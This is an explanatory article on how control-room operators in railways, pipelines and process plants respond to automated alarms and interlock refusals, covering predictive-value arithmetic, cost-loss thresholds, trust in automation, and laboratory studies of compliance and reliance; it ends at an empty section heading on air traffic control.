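# How control-room operators respond when an automated system refuses access or flags a fault

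## What does an operator have to decide when a machine flags a fault or refuses access?

In a control room, a few people remotely run a large technical system such as a railway, a pipeline, a chemical works, the airspace around an airport or the gates of a guarded site. Computers now do most of the routine work. They hold pressures steady, set routes for trains, compare sensor readings with limits and unlock gates for valid badges. The people at the desks, called operators, controllers or signallers depending on the trade, set the goals, watch, and intervene when the machine cannot handle a situation or gets something wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, call this arrangement supervisory control.

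An automated system may report a fault and leave the action to the operator, as a pipeline leak alarm does, or it may refuse permission, as when a railway signal stays red although the signaller has asked for a clear route. Either response can be wrong, so the operator has to decide whether to accept it, look for other evidence or overrule it, often with another job half finished. The decision depends largely on how often the system is right, how serious the consequences of a wrong response would be, and whether the operator can check.

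### What reaches the desk

Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, watched operators in an electrical control room that supplies power to urban and suburban railway lines in London. Two operators share a shift, one of them in charge, and a third desk is kept for emergencies. Each desk has four screens. One gives an overview of the track, two show the direct-current and alternating-current supplies, and the fourth is for handling alarms and switching circuits. A SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system gathers readings from equipment along the line and sends it the operators' commands. When a reading goes out of bounds, a siren sounds and an entry appears on a banner with room for seven alarms. If more are waiting, an arrow takes the colour of the most urgent alarm not shown.

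Alarms were rare. The researchers saw 22 in 18 hours, spread over two day shifts and two night shifts, and the operators had expected 11 of them because of testing or maintenance on the line. The operators otherwise did work such as telephoning signallers and crews, or planning isolations, which cut the current to a stretch of track so that people can work on it. An alarm therefore usually interrupts other work, which the operators named as their main difficulty, above all at peak hours, when they felt pressed to get the service running again. Of the 11 unexpected alarms, they rated five as giving too little information to diagnose the fault and six as giving too much, and those six took about twice as long to handle.

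*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) describes Automated Route Setting (ARS), a program used on parts of the British rail network. Under normal conditions it can run every timetabled train, and it decides which late trains get priority. The signaller monitors ARS, which doesn't show the route it will set next, and has to predict that route from experience. If a poor choice looks likely, the signaller has to set another route first or disable ARS over one section of track.

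Pipeline controllers work farther from what they control. They operate valves and pumps remotely and have to infer a leak from sensor data on a screen. In *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005), the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, examined 13 accidents on lines carrying hazardous liquids. It reported that some aspect of the SCADA system made ten of them more severe, and that the main issue was the delay between a controller recognising a leak and starting to limit it.

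In process plants such as chemical works and refineries, one or two people may run the whole site from a central room. No operator can see all the readings at once, as the consultancy Human Reliability points out in *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, so the alarms determine much of what the operator looks at. The industry-standard definitions reproduced by IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, use the word "alarm" only for a signal of a problem that requires operator action. They define an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, asks that every alarm have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out before the plant's condition worsens. Practice can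 fall far short of this. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours.

### Flags and refusals

A flag, such as one of the London power alarms, is a machine's report that something is wrong, and it leaves the action to the operator. A refusal is a machine's decision to withhold permission, as when a gate stays locked because a reader has rejected a badge. It stands unless a person overrides it.

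Refusals often come from an interlock, a device that blocks an action until set safety conditions are met. Railways have one for routes and signals, called an interlocking. Under the Sydney network rules that RailSafe publishes, the interlocking keeps a signal from showing "proceed" unless the block of track beyond it is empty, no other route conflicts, and the points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another, are set correctly. In a companion RailSafe procedure, the operator at the control panel presses one button for the signal at the start of the route and another for its end. A row of white lights flashes until the points have moved into place, then turns steady, and a green light confirms that the signal has cleared. If a train occupies part of the route, the lights for that part turn red. The operator mostly recognizes a refusal because the steady white row or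 the green light does not appear.

A flag and a refusal differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. After a flag, the process keeps running, so oil continues to flow through a pipe that may be leaking. After a refusal, the process stays stopped, and the train waits at the red signal. An operator can therefore ignore a flag without acting, but overriding a refusal takes a deliberate act and usually a procedure. Repeated false flags tempt the operator to stop looking, while a mistaken refusal is harder to overlook, because trains queue behind it or a crew stands outside a gate, and the operator is tempted to force a way past it.

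A designer who chooses between a flag and a refusal is also choosing how far to depend on the operator. If a safety function needs someone to act on an alarm, engineers count that person as part of the safety system and allow for failure. HSE's *Control systems* guidance gives a typical assumption of one failure to act correctly in every ten demands, even in a well designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may improve to one in a hundred at best. These figures are assumptions for design calculations, not error rates measured at any particular desk. A designer who cannot accept one failure in ten has to build a function that works without the operator, such as an interlock.

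### Four outcomes and three options

A detector that can only sound or stay silent has four possible outcomes. It may sound when there is a fault (a true alarm) or when nothing is wrong (a false alarm). It may stay silent during a fault (a miss) or when nothing is wrong (a correct silence). Systems that refuse access have the same four outcomes. An interlocking may hold a signal at red because a train is in the block ahead, or because a faulty sensor registers a train that is not there. It may clear the signal for an empty block or, most dangerously, for an occupied one. The operator sees the alarm or the red signal and has to judge whether the fault or the train is real.

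According to Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, an operator can comply with an alarm, ignore it, or cross-check it against independent information before accepting or rejecting the machine's decision. In their two-step account, the operator responds straight away if the alarm seems very likely or very unlikely to be right. Otherwise, the operator takes time from other work to cross-check it and then decides. Cross-checking is not always possible. Manzey and colleagues give a remote smoke detector and an in-flight icing alert as cases in which the person has nothing else to consult.

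In the London control room, operators who noticed an alarm routinely made sure it was not false, usually by consulting other sources. Dadashi and colleagues call this stage acceptance. The four screens repeat much of the same information, so operators compared the two current displays to see how far a circuit-breaker failure extended. They usually skipped the comparison for alarms they expected, because they already knew that a crew was working in the area. They were aware that this could lead them to mistake a real fault near the crew for an effect of the maintenance, and they recalled cases in which they had at first attributed an unexpected alarm to engineering work.

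Operators also have to decide what to do when the system is silent, though it seldom feels like a decision. They can leave the process alone or check the readings anyway. Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warning systems, distinguished responses to alarms from responses to silence, first as a possibility raised by an experiment with students in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and then as a general scheme in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting as an alarm directs, and reliance means taking no action while the system is silent. An operator may be strong in compliance and weak in reliance, answering every alarm and still checking the screens between alarms, or the reverse. Researchers disagree about whether false alarms weaken only compliance or reliance too.

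### Why a good detector can give mostly false alarms

Engineers usually rate a detector by its hit rate, the share of real faults that set it off, and its false alarm rate, the share of healthy checks that set it off. Neither figure answers the operator's question, which is whether this alarm, now, is true. Two other quantities do that work:

PPV = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

NPV = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + misses)

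The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of a system's alarms that are true. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cases without an alarm in which nothing is wrong. Manzey and colleagues assume that operators can estimate these two values more or less accurately from experience, but not the hit rate and false alarm rate on the manufacturer's data sheet.

The two pairs of figures can lie very far apart. Take a leak detector that catches 99% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of healthy checks, on a pipeline where one check in 1,000 coincides with a leak. In 100,000 checks the outcomes are these:

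| | Leak | No leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 true alarms | 999 false alarms | 1,098 |
| Silence | 1 miss | 98,901 correct silences | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The PPV is 99 ÷ 1,098, or about 9%, so about ten in every eleven alarms are false, even though the detector is right 99% of the time whether or not there is a leak. This happens because 1% of the 99,900 healthy checks gives 999 false alarms, while 99% of the 100 checks with a leak gives only 99 true ones. The NPV is above 99.99%, so when no alarm sounds, the operator can be very confident that there is no leak.

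In general, with hit rate *h*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b* (the share of checks during which there really is a fault),

PPV = *h* × *b* ÷ (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

When faults are rare, the hit rate hardly affects the PPV. A detector that caught every leak would still have a PPV of about 9%. Cutting false flags from 1% to 0.1% of healthy checks would raise it to about 50%, and reaching 90% would take a false alarm rate of roughly one in 9,000. The base rate matters just as much. If one check in 100 coincided with a leak, the original detector would have a PPV of exactly 50%. At one in 100,000, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be true. Operators can therefore be right to believe an alarm quickly at one site and to doubt an alarm from the same equipment at another. A company that reduces leaks through better maintenance will also make its alarms less believable, even if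 the detector stays the same.

With the same sensor, designers cannot reduce false alarms without missing more faults. A leak detector measures something such as the gap between the flow into a pipe and the flow out of it, and sounds an alarm when the reading passes a threshold. Healthy pipes sometimes give high readings and small leaks sometimes give low ones, so raising the threshold prevents some false alarms but misses more leaks. Signal detection theory is the standard way to calculate this trade-off. If the readings from healthy and leaking pipes follow bell curves of the same width, then raising the threshold of the 99% detector until it flags only 0.1% of healthy checks lowers its hit rate to about 94%. The PPV rises to nearly a half, but the detector misses about six leaks in 100 instead of one. Keeping the 99% hit rate at that false-alarm rate would take a better sensor. Wickens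 and Colcombe (2007) make the same point about hazards in general in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, where they say that when hazards are rare, designers who want few misses have to accept more false alarms.

### What a wrong response costs

A PPV of 9% does not by itself mean that the operator should ignore the alarm. Let *L* be the loss from leaving a real leak unanswered and *S* the cost of a needless shutdown. With no way to check, shutting down is the better bet whenever

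PPV × *L* > (1 − PPV) × *S*.

When 9% of alarms are real (a PPV of 9%), shutting down is the better choice if a leak would cost more than about ten times as much as the shutdown. At a PPV of 50%, the leak only has to cost more than the shutdown. A spill that pollutes a river may well cost a hundred times as much as an idle pump, and then the sensible policy is to shut down at every alarm, even if most of them are false.

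The inequality gives the same answer for every alarm of the same kind, so an operator who followed it strictly would respond to all of them or to none, which researchers call extreme responding. People in experiments often respond instead at a rate close to the share of alarms they believe to be true.

Checking an alarm before acting on it is most useful when the alarm is doubtful and mistakes in both directions are serious. Suppose that a missed leak causes 20 times the loss of a needless shutdown, and that 9% of alarms are true (a PPV of 9%). Always shutting down then wastes an average of 0.91 of a shutdown per alarm, while always ignoring the alarm loses the equivalent of 1.8 shutdowns. A check that settles whether the leak is real is better than either if it loses less than 0.91 of a shutdown, as long as the leak does little extra harm while the operator looks. If 99% of alarms were true,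 the same check would save only a hundredth of a shutdown each time and would hardly ever be worth the delay.

Accepting a mistaken refusal causes a delay, while overriding a correct one may put two trains on the same track. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as the delay, overriding without a check makes sense only when fewer than about one refusal in 10,000 is correct. Refusals from a working interlocking would hardly ever meet that condition. An operator who suspects that a refusal is mistaken therefore needs another way to confirm that the track is empty, and the RailSafe rules allow for a special method of working when train detection fails.

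### How the research began

Research on these decisions took shape in the 1980s, as computers took over control tasks that people used to do by hand. In February 1983, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired a workshop of nine specialists. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the workshop report edited by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), described the operator's new role as supervising an otherwise automated machine and listed trust among the main concepts for studying it. The group cautioned that although operators do less manual control under this arrangement, it still depends on human decisions and so remains open to human error.

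In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled the automatic monitor and the operator as a single detection system, in which both watch the same process through noisy and partly overlapping evidence. Designers usually set an alarm's threshold where the alarm performs best on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance from the pair, because the result depends heavily on how the operator divides attention. They advised taking the operator's workload into account when setting the threshold. Wickens and Colcombe later concluded from that analysis that an alarm may improve a person's performance only if false alarms are relatively infrequent.

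The terms for what goes wrong come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which distinguishes the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. The monitoring failure is called complacency, and it means monitoring a usually reliable system less than its failures warrant. The decision failure is called automation bias, and it means relying on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself, so that the operator repeats its errors. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. A common cause, according to the paper, is false alarms, which often occur because designers set the threshold without considering how rare the fault is. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator.

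### Trust and behaviour

Trust is an obvious explanation for both complacency and disuse. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue for distinguishing trust from behaviour, which everyday speech confuses when it says that people who leave the autopilot on "trust" it. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will further one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it. In a control room, this is the operator's expectation that the system will do its job. Lee and See place intention between trust and behaviour, and circumstances can get in the way at each step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Another may distrust it but use it because the workload leaves no alternative. Lee and See use "reliance" for any dependence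 on automation, whereas Meyer uses it more narrowly for inaction while the system is silent.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust above this level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They add that trust also needs resolution, so that a large change in a system's ability produces a large change in trust, and specificity, so that an operator can trust one function or mode and doubt another. Balfe and colleagues similarly say of signalling that automation may be competent in one set of circumstances and not in another, and that operators should be able to recognise which they are in. Signallers rarely turn ARS off entirely, and generally do so only in extreme disruption, but they often step in to constrain or force a single decision. Balfe and colleagues count such interventions as disuse. That label fits badly when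 the signaller has correctly foreseen a poor choice, since calibrated trust should lead operators to step in where they know the system is weak.

Trust and dependence also have to be measured separately, because a questionnaire about an operator's attitude can't substitute for observing their behaviour, or the reverse. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low, so those who reported more trust in automation did not necessarily depend on it more. The leak detector shows how trust and behaviour can differ without any error by the operator. A controller who has learned that nine alarms in ten are false, but who shuts the line down at every alarm because a spill would cost so much, has low but well-calibrated trust in the alarms and complies with all of them.

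## When do operators answer, check or ignore an alarm in experiments?

For an operator who cannot check an alarm, the rule for when to shut down a pipeline amounts to a threshold for the positive predictive value (PPV). Responding is the better bet when

PPV > C_fa ÷ (C_fa + C_miss),

where C_fa is the cost of a needless response and C_miss is the extra loss from leaving a real fault unanswered. If a missed leak costs 50 times as much as a needless shutdown, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, and an alarm that is true 9% of the time is well above it. Over 100 such alarms, answering them all costs 91 needless shutdowns. Ignoring them all lets nine leaks run, which costs as much as 450 shutdowns. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold rises to 50%, and the operator should respond only when an alarm is more likely to be true than false.

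Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* analysed what a rational person would do about a warning, using a simplified cockpit warning of carburettor ice, which can make an engine fail. Weather forecasters call this kind of calculation the cost–loss problem. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004) modified the standard version because a forecast's benefit also depends on how many people act on it, and therefore on how many warnings are false alarms.

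In an experiment, researchers can set the PPV and the costs, so they know the best response in advance and can compare it with what people do.

### Alarms that nobody can check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students on a computer simulation of a chemical plant's control room. Participants had to keep the plant supplied by working out how much of each chemical to order, a subtraction they had 15 seconds to do. Meanwhile, about six containers of finished product a minute arrived at a control station. An automatic monitor showed a green light if it classed the product as good, and otherwise a red light with a message. The participant then had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass.

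In every condition, the monitor caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only how often containers were bad, from 5% to 81%, which gave PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each participant worked at one PPV. Participants first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw a table of the monitor's true record, so they knew how far to trust a red light. A right decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, while a correct order earned 1.5. The points counted towards a cash bonus that could more than double the basic payment.

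In the first experiment, 56 participants had no information except the light. By the second block of 100 containers, participants whose light had a PPV of 0.1 answered only about 16% of alarms, while those whose light had a PPV of 0.7 or 0.9 answered nearly all of them. The response rate rose sharply between PPVs of 0.5 and 0.7. Slower or fewer responses after many false alarms are known as the cry-wolf effect. In a 1995 study by Getty and colleagues, described in Manzey and colleagues' review, people answered quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and markedly more slowly when only 25% were.

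Participants behaved very differently from one another, which the averages conceal. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all of them. Those who ignored or answered nearly all their alarms were using extreme responding, the all-or-none policy that follows from the threshold.

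In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a habit called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

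Probability matching wastes information when operators can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers them all is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The loss grows when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In the pipeline example, a controller who answered nine alarms in every 100, to match the 9% that are true, would catch fewer than one of the nine leaks on average. The total loss would equal about 418 shutdowns, which is hardly better than ignoring every alarm and more than four times the loss from answering them all.

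Manzey and colleagues found less matching than Bliss and colleagues had, and their data show that a group average can look like matching even when most people in the group are not matching. In the group with a PPV of 0.1, seven of the 12 people ignored almost every alarm, four answered about a fifth of them, and one answered them all. Together they averaged a 16% response rate, which is close to perfect matching. The people with mixed responses tended to answer more often than matching would predict, averaging 47% at a PPV of 0.3 and 66% at 0.5, though the difference at 0.3 could have been chance. Manzey and colleagues suppose that these participants were reluctant simply to ignore alarms and compromised between the alarms and the orders.

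Because both kinds of wrong decision lost the same number of points, the threshold in this experiment was a PPV of 0.5. Ignoring every alarm was therefore the best policy at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.5, it made no difference to the points from the containers but left more time for orders. Participants at these three PPVs sent more orders than those at 0.7 and 0.9. The 16 people who ignored nearly every alarm acted sensibly given the payoffs, while the others earned fewer points than they could have.

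The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would go on ignoring such alarms if a miss were penalised 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the equal penalties may have raised the number of ignored alarms, and that in real plants a miss is often much the worse mistake. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation on 138 students, also varied how critical the alarms were. Criticality changed how often, how quickly and how accurately the students responded, but only modestly. If operators adjust so little to the stakes, an organisation can't count on them to work out the right threshold for responding. Where nobody can check an alarm and a miss would have very serious consequences, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to answer every alarm whatever its PPV, as airline pilots already must with their collision-avoidance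 system.

People also tend to follow a signal even when they would do better not to. In the group with a PPV of 0.9, so many containers were bad that only 41% of the green lights were correct. Reworking the green-lit containers would have earned more than passing them, yet only two of the ten participants did so consistently. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students used a warning indicator in a task like controlling a production process. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. These were hardest to ignore when the display combined the warning with the reading the students had to judge.

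### Alarms that people can check

In the other three experiments, Manzey and colleagues let participants check whether the light was correct. Participants could open a menu, select the container and, after a two-second delay, see an image of the heat inside it, which was always accurate. The check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on orders. In one experiment, participants also had to read the pressure, which almost doubled the checking time. Another kept the single reading but added a third task. The table gives the most common response to an alarm in each case.

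| Experiment | Participants | Means of checking | PPV 0.1 | PPV 0.5 | PPV 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | None | Ignore | Mixed | Answer |
| 2 | 80 | One reading, about 8 seconds | Check | Check | Check |
| 3 | 60 | Two readings, about 14 seconds | Check | Check | Check |
| 4 | 60 | One reading, with a third task to do | Ignore | Check | Answer |

When an eight-second check was available, participants checked nearly all the alarms at PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3, even though most checks only confirmed that nothing was wrong. The cry-wolf effect practically disappeared: of the 32 people in those two groups, only two ignored more than half of their alarms, and nobody ignored 90%. The researchers had expected people to check mainly at middling PPVs, where the outcome is most uncertain, and to ignore alarms that were nearly always false.

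When participants had the means and time to check alarms, they made the best decisions with the least believable ones. They decided correctly on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1, but only 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9, because people with better alarms often acted on them without checking.

Checking alarms left participants less time for orders. Those whose alarms had PPVs of 0.5 or less sent an average of about 61 orders a block, compared with about 75 in the experiment without checks. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking", but judging by the points, that label seems to fit only the alarms with the lowest PPVs. The 14 lost orders were worth about 21 points. At a PPV of 0.1, a block contained about 42 alarms. Ignoring them all would have earned about 68 points, and getting 98% of them right by checking earned about 81, a gain of 13 points that did not make up for the lost orders. At a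 PPV of 0.3, ignoring the alarms would have earned about 37 points and checking them about 85, a gain of 48 points that far exceeded the loss. In a real plant, where a miss can do far more harm than a needless response, checking would be worthwhile at even lower PPVs.

Participants were more willing to risk acting on a false alarm than missing a real fault. When 90% of alarms were correct (a PPV of 0.9), they mostly complied without checking and accepted a 10% chance of reworking a good container. When only 10% were correct, they would not accept the same 10% chance of passing a bad one, although the penalty was identical. Playing a chemical plant operator may have made a miss feel worse than the lost points alone would justify. Manzey and colleagues also suggest a more general bias, in which people more readily forgive a mistake made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

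Making the check longer had little effect. Participants checked somewhat less often overall when it took 14 seconds, but the pattern of responses stayed the same, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Extra work had a much larger effect. When participants also had to change the coolant in the plant's tanks, a sequence of valve operations lasting at least 40 seconds, they ignored most alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and complied directly with most at 0.7. Three of the 12 people at 0.1 ignored more than 90%. At 0.3, participants still checked alarms more often than they ignored them or complied directly.

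An operator with time to spare will thus tend to check doubtful alarms, while a busy one will tend to respond according to the alarm's reputation. Manzey and colleagues summarise a 2003 review by Bliss of his own experiments, all of which used PPVs between 0.50 and 0.75. When people could check alarms, no more than 12% used extreme responding, but the figure reached 52% when they could not.

Checking an alarm in the simulation removed all doubt, but a pipeline controller who looks at another pressure reading may still be unsure. Participants answered an alarm with a single click, and Manzey and colleagues warn that this may have exaggerated how readily people comply when the PPV is high, because a real response usually takes much more work. The participants were students dealing with one kind of alarm, and only field studies can show whether working operators behave the same way.

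### Do false alarms affect what people do during silence?

Meyer distinguishes compliance with alarms from reliance on silence. A rational operator needs to know only the positive predictive value (PPV) when an alarm sounds, and only the negative predictive value (NPV) when it is silent. False alarms should therefore weaken compliance but not reliance, and misses should weaken reliance but not compliance.

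The prediction matters to designers who set an alarm to sound readily so that it misses few events. If the prediction holds, operators answer the alarm more slowly but can safely do other work while it is silent. If false alarms weaken reliance too, operators also spend the silent periods checking readings that the alarm was meant to monitor.

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports a test of the prediction with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In each 30-second trial, they had to press a key if the gauge's needle had left its permitted range. This failure occurred in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group worked unaided, and another had a spoken alert that was always correct. A false-alarm group had an alert that sounded for all 40 failures but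 also in 32 of the 40 trials without one. A miss group had an alert that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

Misses had the effect Meyer had predicted. When the alert sounded, the miss group reacted about as fast (0.37 seconds) as the group with the perfect alert (0.41 seconds). The false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds, which suggests that its members looked at the gauge before accepting the alert. They still accepted about a third of the false alarms.

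Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how accurately people tracked the target early in each trial, before any alert or failure. Someone who relies on the alert can ignore the gauge during this period and track accurately. The average tracking error was 182 in the miss group, 243 in the false-alarm group, and roughly 100 to 130 with a perfect alert or none. The difference between the miss and false-alarm groups could have been chance, but the false-alarm group clearly did worse than the group with the perfect alert. The false-alarm group's alert never missed a failure, so its members could have left the gauge alone until the alert sounded. Their tracking errors suggest that they watched it anyway, contrary to Meyer's prediction.

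Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Frequent alerts may have disrupted the tracking. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may have damaged trust in the whole system. Or people may have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert. The researchers doubted this last explanation because the false-alarm group was slower to decide when an alert came.

The design of the experiment nevertheless makes it plausible that participants looked at the gauge early to prepare for a check, rather than because they doubted that silence meant there was no fault. The false-alarm group heard an alert in 72 of its 80 trials, always between five and 12 seconds after the start, and nearly half of the alerts were false. Operators could not prepare in this way all day for alarms as rare as those in the London electrical control room.

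In two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots tracked a target while an alert warned them of aircraft on a collision course. The alert was 75% accurate in both experiments, but it made equal numbers of false alarms and misses in one and four false alarms for every miss in the other. Pilots complied less with the alert that made more false alarms, but they tracked the target better with it. This fits Meyer's account, in which pilots who expect few misses can ignore the traffic display until the alert comes.

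The low-PPV groups in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment provide stronger evidence against a general loss of reliance. The group with the worst alarms, 90% of them false, had the most reliable green lights, with an NPV of 0.98, and hardly ever checked them. At a slightly lower NPV of 0.93, participants checked about 40% of green lights. Participants distinguished sharply between the two signals and were very sensitive to even a few misses. However, Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that changing how often containers were bad altered the PPV and NPV together, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of either.

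In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Günzler, one of whom had made the prediction, separately varied how often red and green cues were right. Sixty students searched blurred grids of nine digits for a 3, which was present half the time. In some blocks, a red or green cue appeared two seconds before each grid, indicating whether it contained a 3. For half of the students, red cues were right 90% of the time and green cues either 75% or 95%. For the rest, green cues were right 90% of the time and red cues either 75% or 95%. Students gained as many points for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one.

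The researchers measured how much each cue changed a student's willingness to report a 3, compared with blocks that had no cues. Students complied with red cues about equally whether the green ones were 75% or 95% correct. However, they relied on green cues when red cues were 95% correct but not at all when red cues were 75% correct, even though the green cues were equally accurate in both cases.

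This supports Dixon and colleagues and avoids some of the problems with their experiment. Both kinds of error occurred in the same system, and a visible cue came before every picture, so nobody had to prepare for a sudden alert. The students also learned after every picture whether they had been right, which counts against the idea that false alarms matter more only because misses go unnoticed. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so that any sign of unreliability makes them reluctant to skip checking when there is no alarm. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a small effect of misses on compliance.

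The students also gave the cues too little weight. They would have done better by following the cue every time than by weighing it against a blurred picture. On a standard measure of how well someone separates targets from non-targets, the less accurate cues alone would have scored 1.93, while students using both the cues and the pictures scored about 1.5 to 1.6. The gap was wider with the more accurate cues, which alone would have scored 3.03, while the students scored at most about 2.4.

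In another experiment, Chancey and Handley (2016, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*) gave 88 people a simulated flight with a signalling system that was 90% or 60% reliable. Its errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance, so the experiment did not find the crossover.

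These results give good support to half of Meyer's prediction. None of these experiments found that misses weaken compliance. False alarms consistently weaken compliance but only sometimes weaken reliance. Two of the experiments that tested the effect on reliance used such different tasks that no single feature explains why their results disagree.

When an alarm misses faults, people's other work also suffers, because they watch more closely to compensate. In *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) gave 65 students three simultaneous tasks, one of which was to watch for faults. Some did this unaided, while the others had alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of the faults. All the groups with alarms spotted faults better than the unaided group, but the group with the least reliable alarm had to give the gauges more attention and did worse on one of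 the other tasks. This agrees with an earlier meta-analysis of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon, summarised by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability fell below about 70%.

### When trust explains the response

False alarms may make people respond less by lowering their trust. To test this, researchers measure both trust and behaviour and look for mediation, meaning that the alarm's errors change people's trust and that this change accounts for at least part of the change in their responses.

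Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, studied the container task without checks, in what appear to be the same 56 people as in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment. Participants estimated how often the alarms were true and rated their trust in them. Their estimates followed the real PPV fairly closely, but were too low when it was 0.7 or 0.9 and too high when it was 0.1. The response rate correlated more strongly with these estimates (0.65) than with trust (0.35), and trust did not mediate the effect of the estimates on the response rate.

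Strangely, the trust ratings were lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and higher at 0.1, where nine alarms in ten were false. Wiczorek and Manzey think that participants were mainly rating how predictable the alarms were. An alarm that is nearly always false is more predictable than one that is false half the time, so people know what to do about it. The ratings may therefore have measured something other than whether participants expected the system to do its job, which would make their weak link with behaviour less surprising.

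In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015) gave 44 people a flight simulation with a signalling system. They measured trust halfway through the session, so that the rating came before the behaviour it was meant to explain. Trust accounted for part of the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the signals. It did not explain how quickly they reacted, or any of the difference between systems whose errors were mostly false alarms and systems whose errors were mostly misses.

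Chancey and Handley ran an experiment with 88 people to test when an alarm system's errors affect people's responses through trust. They argued that this can happen only if people have a noticeable choice about whether to depend on the system and take some risk by depending on it. They therefore placed half of the participants in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group. They also asked about three grounds for trust: how well the system performed, how it worked, and what its designers meant it to do. Overall, false alarms affected compliance through trust, but the evidence favoured the view that misses did not affect reliance through trust. Chancey and Handley concluded that compliance and reliance do not reflect two separate kinds of trust.

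The separate grounds for trust mattered only in the high-risk group, where false alarms affected compliance through people's view of the system's purpose, and reliance through their view of how the system worked. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), a dissertation on the same experiment, traces both effects to people's opinion of how well the system performed.

This indirect effect may help explain why false alarms weaken reliance in some experiments but not in others. People who dislike a system that keeps giving false alarms may still leave the gauges unchecked while it is silent if little is at stake, but keep checking them if a miss would be serious. Nobody has yet shown that this accounts for the conflicting results, and Dixon and colleagues found the effect in a laboratory task where mistakes had little consequence for the students. But if risk does strengthen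 the effect, frequent false alarms are more likely to weaken operators' reliance in a control room than most of these experiments suggest.

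## Do false alarms make working operators miss real ones?

In the experiments, people who could check an alarm seldom ignored it, even when nine alarms in ten were false, unless they were too busy with other work. The field evidence is mixed. Air traffic controllers get many false alerts and still appear to deal with the real conflicts. Pipeline controllers, however, have kept pumping oil into a broken pipe through hours of leak alarms because they thought the alarms were false.

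### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

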